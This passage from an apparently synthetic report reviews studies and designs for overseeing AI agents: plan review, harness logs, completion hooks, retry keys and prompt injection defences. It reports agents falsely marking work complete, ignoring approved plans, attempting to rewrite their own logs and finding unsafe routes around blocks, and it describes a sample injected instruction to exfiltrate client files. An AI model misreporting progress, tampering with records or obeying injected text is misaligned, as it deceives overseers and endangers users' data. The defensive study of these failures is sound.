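- yes-or-no criteria for each phase, with a command that tests each one or a note that a person must judge it.

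The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion, and then send the plan back for revision.

Sixteen developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager: a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and manual ordering within lists. They used the structured format for one feature and their agent's ordinary plan mode for the other. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. The developers stopped after accepting each plan, and agents later carried out all 32 without human help.

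The structured format led to more comments, especially about what the software should do and how to verify it:

| Purpose of the comment | Structured format | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Required behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| How to build the feature | 6 | 7 |
| Questions and requests for detail | 25 | 14 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Instructions about the session | 2 | 8 |
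| Approval of a specific proposal | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

One developer, for example, asked for the trash to keep bookmarks for 30 days and show how many days remained. The finished feature did both.

Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes with the structured format and 8 with the ordinary one. Developers felt more in control with the structured format and were more willing to let the agent proceed. But they scored no better on a three-question quiz about the code and their plan, so their greater willingness may not reflect better understanding. With so few questions and only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in scores.

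#### What reached the code

The researchers traced 51 of the developers' requests from the accepted plans to the code, the tests and the agents' recorded actions. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 requests in structured plans and 11 of the 18 in ordinary plans. Six of the seven failures in ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. In one case, the accepted plan required the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement, but the session log contains no such comparison.

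This difference is promising but not conclusive. The 51 requests came from 13 developers and only two features, and the two sets contained different kinds of request. The structured system also gave the agents extra instructions while they worked, so the plan format may not be the reason they were more reliable.

All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, as did 16 that agents had built without a plan. One of the 32 passed although the agent had stopped after the server work and never made the planned web and mobile changes. The tests did not cover the interface, but comparing the code with the plan revealed the missing changes.

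For this reason, *Waypoint* recommends that completion records also show where the agent departed from the plan and what it left out or did not check. Agents using the structured format marked as complete all 161 criteria they could test, and attached evidence such as a command's output. They left the other 49 for people to judge. But these agents had failed to carry out two of the developers' requests, so even a full set of completion marks needs an independent check.

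### Trust in plausible plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people can recognise a flawed plan. They analysed results from 248 people, recruited online, who had used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither:

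| Task | Plan quality (out of 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the sound ones. Trust was most clearly misplaced in the currency plan, which put both exchanges into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. Trusting the credit card plan was more reasonable, because that plan usually led to the correct result despite its flaws.

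People were right that the trip plan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Across the experiment, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan (33%) ended with a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

#### When involvement helped

Letting people edit the plan raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10% and 13%, but most participants still did not fix the fault. When the plan was already sound, as it was for the alarms, letting people edit it lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% among those who could not correct the actions, and from 89% to 82% among those who could.

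Correcting actions during execution helped most with the trip, where it raised success from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. On the other tasks, it did not significantly change whether the result was correct. People's involvement therefore helped when they could correct the particular fault, but it also made the work more demanding.

The experiment had about 60 people in each group, enough to detect large effects like these. It is weaker evidence about plans in general, because it included only three flawed plans, all for tasks that people considered riskier. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are out of date. People's trust in tidy plans may have changed less, but nobody has repeated the experiment with a current model.

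### Approving one action at a time

An agent can also ask for permission before each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second had a model review them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and marked each one "allow", "ask" or "never".

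The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action. People in the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when the agent asked.

An approval therefore shows that a person permitted an action, but not that it was part of the original task. The 133 approvals should not all count as mistakes, because some participants may have been happy with the extra actions and none risked their own money or files.

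### How people check finished work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers. They rarely watched their agents work and relied mainly on reviewing the result, often with the help of four shortcuts:

- treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did;
- treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct;
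- spot-checking the code and the agent's explanations by eye;
- trusting the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One developer said of reviewing an agent's work, "I just look at the plan", while another read and approved every line. Reviewing only the plan is risky, because agents followed their own plans in only 12% to 68% of runs in the experiment by Oota and colleagues.

Interviews like these are good for discovering what people do and why. If one developer in ten used a shortcut, a random sample of 17 would include at least one of them 83% of the time. But they are a poor way to measure how common a shortcut is. If two of 17 randomly chosen developers mentioned it, the true share could be anywhere from under 2% to over 35%. This sample was also not random, since 12 of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers.

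#### When the tests pass but the code is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people check code that has passed its tests. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests missed. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

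Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check it:

| Stage of checking | Cases that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did anything beyond running the supplied tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
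| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages. The largest loss came from checks that were too general. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

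Success ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is not yet reliable but justifies a larger study.

#### A clearer display

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make checking easier in three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's displayed log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two. In the second, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked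 reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each was linked to the relevant screenshots or text, and a tick showed that a requirement had apparently been met. Participants then judged whether the agent's answers were correct. The published averages imply these counts:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
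| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time when correctly rejecting an answer | 271 s | 230 s |

People caught no more wrong answers with the new display. They made two more correct judgements because they rejected fewer right answers. The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a real improvement or decline in accuracy. The rise in confidence is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from almost no effect to a very large one.

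The ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. Displaying an agent's self-report more clearly can therefore make a false claim more convincing.

### What an approved plan settles

An approved plan settles what the agent may do, how far the work extends and how to judge the result. In the file-moving example, each of these leaves something to check:

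| | Settled by the approved plan | Still to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may delete the originals after comparing the counts | The log must show that the comparison came first |
| Scope | The move covers 300 client files | The log and the folders must show that the agent changed nothing else |
| Standard for the result | The new folder must hold all 300 files before the deletion | A fresh listing must show that it does |

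The agent's final message is too short to contain most of this evidence. Software that blocks steps outside the plan can enforce the permission, but it can't confirm that a permitted copy command created a file.

An approved plan can still be wrong. If the firm approves a plan without the comparison, the agent has permission to delete what may be the only copies. The permission also covers only the plan the firm saw. If the agent discovers that two clients have files with the same name and decides to keep only the newer one, it needs new approval, because the firm agreed to a move that would preserve all 300.

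## How working systems keep the plan apart from the record

An agent may not follow its approved plan, so developers have designed harnesses to collect evidence of what it does. Most published descriptions of these systems come from the companies that sell them. These descriptions explain the designs in detail but rarely include controlled tests.

### An editable plan and a permanent log

A plan has to be easy to change. In Claude Code, for example, the agent can delete an item from its task list when the item is no longer needed. The calls that created and deleted the item remain in an append-only log, which has to preserve old entries, so software can add to it but can't change or remove what is already there.

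Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service built around such a log. The service has three parts: the session, which is the log of everything that happened; the harness; and the sandbox, where the agent runs code and edits files. In an earlier version, all three shared one container (an isolated environment on a server), so the session was lost if the container failed. Now the harness writes each event to the session log, which is stored outside both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's main reasons for this design are crash recovery and password protection. Though Anthropic doesn't give it as a reason, the design should also make it harder for an agent to rewrite its own history, as the OpenAI agents that METR investigated tried to do.

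A logged request may still differ from the call that ran. Anthropic warns that if the model misnames a field when it updates its task list, Claude Code can correct the name before running the call, but the message stream keeps the model's original version. A developer therefore has to read the result as well as the request to find out what happened.

Plans can also conflict with each other. *Enable plan tool by default (#5384)*, by the Codex developer pakrym-oai (2025), made Codex's planning tool always available in October 2025. Vaughan (2026), in *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, reports that the tool has been off by default since 31 August 2026. Agents connected to an outside task tracker, such as Linear or Jira, had sometimes updated the tracker, sometimes Codex's own plan and sometimes both, so the two showed different progress. Vaughan recommends telling the agent that the outside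 tracker is the "canonical source of truth". This settles which plan people should read, but the agent also updates the tracker, so an item marked finished there is no better evidence that the work was done than a tick in Codex's plan.

Both products also have a plan mode. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)* tells Codex to work in three phases and to discuss the plan with the user before finalising it. Vaughan explains that with the planning tool off, the display keeps showing the plan as the user approved it, without marking steps as completed. This makes the display less useful for following progress but a better record of what the user approved.

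### Working out the current state

An agent that resumes a task can rebuild the current state from the log or inspect the environment again. To rebuild the state, the harness starts from the known initial state and applies every logged result in order. This shows who did what and when, but it also reproduces any false result in the log. If the storage system reported success without creating a folder, the rebuilt state will include that folder, but a fresh listing will show that it is missing.

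According to Xu and colleagues, the AndroidWorld benchmark inspects the environment, counting a messaging task as complete only when the intended message is in the phone's database of text messages. The database entry shows that the phone recorded the message, but doesn't show whether anyone received it.

Magentic-One is a 2024 Microsoft system in which a coordinating model directs several agents and keeps two ledgers. The task ledger contains known facts, facts still to find, educated guesses and the plan. For the progress ledger, the coordinator regularly answers questions such as whether the request is satisfied, whether the agents are repeating themselves and who should act next. If progress stalls for too long, it revises the task ledger, including the plan.

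When Magentic-One's developers replaced this coordinator with a simpler one that lacked the full ledgers, performance on a set of general research questions fell by 31%. The ledgers seem to help agents finish tasks, but the simpler coordinator also lacked other functions, and the test measured only the final answers, not whether the progress entries were true. Because a model writes both ledgers, the progress ledger is a frequent self-report rather than an independent record of what happened.

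InfiAgent, a 2026 system, stores its state as files in a task directory. Before each decision, it builds the model's context from a snapshot of that directory and a fixed number of recent actions, so the context does not grow with the length of the task. This works best when the files are the product, as in a literature review. If the agent is changing a firm's storage system, the directory contains only notes about that system, so the agent still has to check the system itself.

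### Ticking a step only after a check

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes agents that built web applications over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Some agents attempted the whole application at once and ran out of context with a feature half built. Others, in later sessions, saw that much of the work was done and declared the project finished.

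Anthropic's solution was to have the first session write a detailed list of features, each with steps for testing it and the entry "passes": false. For a copy of Claude's own website, the list had more than 200 features. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe what each later session does:

1. It reads the progress notes.
2. It starts the application and runs a basic test.
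3. It chooses one feature that does not pass yet.
4. It builds the feature and tries it in a browser.
5. If the feature works, it saves the code and changes "false" to "true".

Such a list lets an agent in a late session see what is missing. But the agent changes the entries itself, and nothing forces it to test first. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's work, reports that agents marked features as complete after narrow tests, without noticing that the features did not work for a user. Testing in a browser helped greatly, but the testing tool could not detect the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that used them had more bugs.

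Anthropic also told the agents that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. It stored the list as structured data because models overwrote structured data less often than ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson, who work at Anthropic, note that the format does not prevent such edits. As ZenML points out, Anthropic published no completion rates or bug counts, so the evidence for this design is its developers' experience.

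#### Letting a program refuse the tick

A harness can enforce the check. Claude Code supports hooks, which are programs that run at set moments, and Anthropic lists one that runs when the agent is about to mark a task as completed. According to *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, if the program exits with code 2, Claude Code leaves the task open and sends the program's error message to the agent. For the first step of the file move, the program could list the parent folder and exit with code 2 if the new folder is missing.

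The enforcement has gaps. Normally only exit code 2 blocks the tick, so if the checking program crashes with another code, the agent can still tick off the task. The hook also depends on the task-list tools, which newer Claude models do not have by default.

#### Checks by language models

RunAgent uses language models to check its steps. Before it starts, a model call derives a list of constraints from the task, for example that a meeting must fall within working hours. After a step, the system decides whether any constraints need checking and selects the relevant ones. One model call then explains whether each has been violated, and another turns the explanation into a verdict.

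Srivastava and colleagues tested the value of these constraint checks on 1,000 scheduling problems, using GPT-4o:

| Method | Matched the reference answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o follows the plan by itself | 46.9% |
| RunAgent without constraint checks | 75.4% |
| RunAgent | 81.1% |

The last difference, 5.7 percentage points, is unlikely to be due to chance. However, most of RunAgent's advantage came from its other parts, such as running steps separately and using code for calculations. The scores also understate its accuracy, because the researchers found on inspection that 51 of the 188 answers that did not match the reference were correct.

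RunAgent keeps a running summary of finished steps, which Srivastava and colleagues say contains only verified facts. Their procedure does not guarantee this, because when a step fails, the system adds a fallback answer to the same history as the verified results without checking it. The system can then use that answer to check later steps. Labelling fallback answers as unverified would distinguish them from verified results.

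A separate agent can also do the checking. In a March 2026 article on harness design, Anthropic describes a builder and an evaluator that agreed in writing on what "done" meant before the builder wrote any code. For one stage of a game-making application, the agreement had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the running application as a person would. At first it found real bugs but would "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. Its verdicts became reasonable only after several rounds of comparing its logs with a person's judgement and rewriting its instructions.

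### Resuming without doing something twice

A checkpoint is a saved state from which an interrupted run can continue. In Anthropic's hosted service, a new harness fetches the session log and resumes after the last event. OpenAI (2026) offers a managed version of Codex that also handles recovery. Agents that write code can use saved versions of it as checkpoints and return to one after a bad change. This restores the files but can't undo a sent email or a payment. Restoring can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) includes a fix for an undo command that damaged changes waiting to be saved.

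Recovery is difficult when the harness crashes between starting an action and logging its result. Suppose the agent emails its report to the firm and the harness crashes before it logs the mail service's reply. The log then contains a call with no result. The email may or may not have gone out, and sending it again could produce a duplicate.

A retry key, which programmers call an idempotency key, solves this if the service supports it:

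1. The harness creates a unique key for the action and logs it before sending the request.
2. The service carries out the action and stores the result under the key.
3. If the harness receives no reply, it sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without repeating the action.

The harness has to use the same key for every attempt at one action, because the service would treat a new key as a new request. If the service does not support keys, the agent should check the sent folder for the email before trying again.

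A retry key prevents an action from being repeated but does not make the stored result true. If the storage system recorded "success" without creating the folder, every retry with the same key would return the same false result. Once a listing shows that the folder is missing, the harness needs a new key for the next attempt.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

In the basic Codex loop, the work ends when the model writes a message to the user. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a stricter mode in which the user sets a goal, such as reducing a website's response time below 120 milliseconds while all tests still pass. After each round of work, Codex compares the evidence with the goal and continues if the goal has not been met. If Codex runs out of budget first, the system records a separate status so that the result is not mistaken for success.

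In Codex CLI's goal mode, the agent must list the goal's requirements, match each one to evidence and inspect the actual files or test output before marking the goal complete (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*). This is more demanding than a general request to check the work. But the agent still does the audit and sets the status itself, so it can mark an unfinished goal complete if it misreads the evidence.

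OpenAI's guide also shows how a report can preserve uncertainty. Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper on training neural networks to hedge investments. One entry in its report had this form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The trained strategy approximates the known best hedge when trading is free |
| Evidence | Price checks, histograms and plots of the hedge |
| Status | Close approximate reproduction |
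| Remaining uncertainty | The original training data, random seeds and saved models are unavailable |

A reader can see that Codex rebuilt the result approximately and did not rerun the original experiment. A program could check such an entry only if the evidence field pointed to particular log entries it could open, such as "log entry 412", instead of giving a description such as "price checks". Liu's program for deciding when an agent may stop relied on such links.

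### When a summary keeps the plan and loses the evidence

To shorten a long context, a harness can summarise old messages or, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes, remove old tool results. Prabaker and Wilson warn that summaries lose information and can drift from the original. Plans tend to survive this shortening. When Codex's planning tool is on, its summarising instructions refer to the plan, and the harness stores the plan separately from the conversation. Vaughan explains that without such a record, an agent may lose track of its work and repeat finished steps.

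This selection can make a false tick look more reliable. Suppose the agent in the file-moving example has ticked "copy the files", and its context contains 300 success messages and one listing that shows a single file. The harness then replaces the tool results with the summary "Copied all 300 client files to the new folder." The tick and the summary now agree, and the one result that contradicted them is gone.

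Mehta and Datta found that keeping the plan does not make up for losing the history. The agent can still recover lost results if the harness has stored them elsewhere. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness can fetch any part of the session log, such as the events just before a particular action. But an agent that relies on its summary has no reason to check the log. One solution is to store the number of the supporting log entry with each step marked done, so that the summary points to the evidence. Another is to require a fresh listing before every irreversible step, whatever the context contains.

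Prabaker and Wilson also recommend a timestamped work log that records what the agent tried, which bug the evaluator found, what the fix was and whether it worked. The log helps a new session understand the project, but it is another self-report if the agent writes it.

### The file move with these safeguards

Suppose the firm's agent now works in a harness with an append-only log and a program that must approve every tick. As before, the storage system reports success for the new folder but does not create it. The log would look like this:

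| Log entry | Event | Status of step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent calls the command to create the folder | in progress |
| 2 | The storage system returns "success" | in progress |
| 3 | The agent asks to tick step 1 | in progress |
| 4 | The program lists the parent folder, finds no new folder and refuses | in progress |
| 5 | The agent tries again, with a new retry key | in progress |
| 6 | The storage system returns "success" | in progress |
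| 7 | The agent asks to tick step 1 again | in progress |
| 8 | The program finds the new folder and allows the tick | done, citing entry 8 |

The harness catches the silent failure at entry 4, before the agent has copied any files. If the second attempt had also failed, a retry limit would have stopped the run and passed the problem to a person.

The program also lists the new folder after every 50 copies. Before the deletion, it compares the names and checksums (short codes computed from each file's contents) of all 300 files. The harness blocks the delete command until this comparison succeeds, and then lets the agent delete only the files that were compared.

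If the harness crashes during the copying, its replacement reads the log to see which copies were under way and lists the new folder to see which files exist. If it can't tell whether a copy finished, it can safely repeat the copy, because doing so only replaces a file with an identical one. At the end, the report links "300 files copied" to the comparison and "originals deleted" to a final listing of the old folder.

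### What can still go wrong

Each check can detect only some errors. The program compares checksums as well as counting the copies, because a count of 300 would not reveal that half of them were empty. In Anthropic's experiments, the evaluator found a programming error that the application's unit tests had missed and that could have caused failures in real use. The evaluator also tested a music program by operating its controls, but it could not hear the results, and the people who listened found the music poor.

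The state can also change after the check. A colleague might edit one of the original files after the comparison, and deleting that file would destroy the only copy of the edit. The harness can reduce this risk by locking the old folder or by deleting each file only if it has not changed since the comparison. Moving the originals to a trash folder for a month would also give people time to notice mistakes.

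Blocking unsafe actions does not guarantee a good result. Dantas and colleagues cite one study in which a harness blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled transactions. Even so, in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. The evidence for it comes from that single study, and they rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low.

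#### The cost of checking

Checks also take time and money. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request for a game maker to a single agent and to a larger system with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the larger system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's game displayed its characters, but they did not respond to the controls. The larger system's game was playable, with some faults. Each system was run only once, and the larger one also planned more features, so the comparison does not isolate the value of checking.

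Anthropic first removed many parts of its system at once, which made the results worse and hid which parts mattered, so it then removed one at a time. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, it stopped dividing the work into stages and ran the evaluator only after the build. The evaluator became unnecessary for work the model could do reliably by itself, but it remained useful for harder work. In the music program, for example, it found a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything. These were informal ablations, judged by one developer on a few applications.

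Many checks take much less compute than running a second agent. Listing the new folder after each of the 300 copies would take 300 extra calls, while listing it after every 50 would take six.

### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

For security, some designers want to prevent new observations from changing the plan. An agent that reads files, emails or web pages may come across instructions written by an attacker, such as "send all client files to this address". This is called prompt injection. A ReAct agent chooses its next action after reading the text, so it may follow those instructions.

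Del Rosario and colleagues recommend plan-then-execute partly because the planner sees only the user's request and fixes the sequence of actions before the agent opens any untrusted file. If a plan for moving files has no step for sending email, and the executor accepts only planned steps, text in a client's file can't add one.

An attacker can change the details of a step even when the sequence of steps is fixed. Suppose the plan is to find an address in a document and send a report to it. An attacker who can edit the document can change the address without changing the plan. CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. One model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks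 whether data from its source may go to the call's destination. On a benchmark of agent tasks, CaMeL solved 77% with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent without them.

Other protections do not depend on the plan. Anthropic's hosted service keeps passwords and access tokens outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs, so injected instructions can't get that code to read them there.

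Fixing the plan in advance makes it harder for the agent to respond to surprises that are not attacks. If the new folder is missing, the agent needs a step that the planner may not have included. The planner can provide for this with a rule such as "if the folder is missing, try once more, then stop and ask". If the program that lists the folder returns only "present" or "missing" to the executor, no text from a client's file can influence the choice.

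This is a good reason for a firm whose files come from many outsiders to give the plan strict authority over what the agent may do. But the plan remains poor evidence of what the agent did. If the fixed plan omits the check for the folder and the comparison before deletion, the storage system can falsely report success and the firm can lose 299 files without any attacker, even if the executor follows every step exactly.
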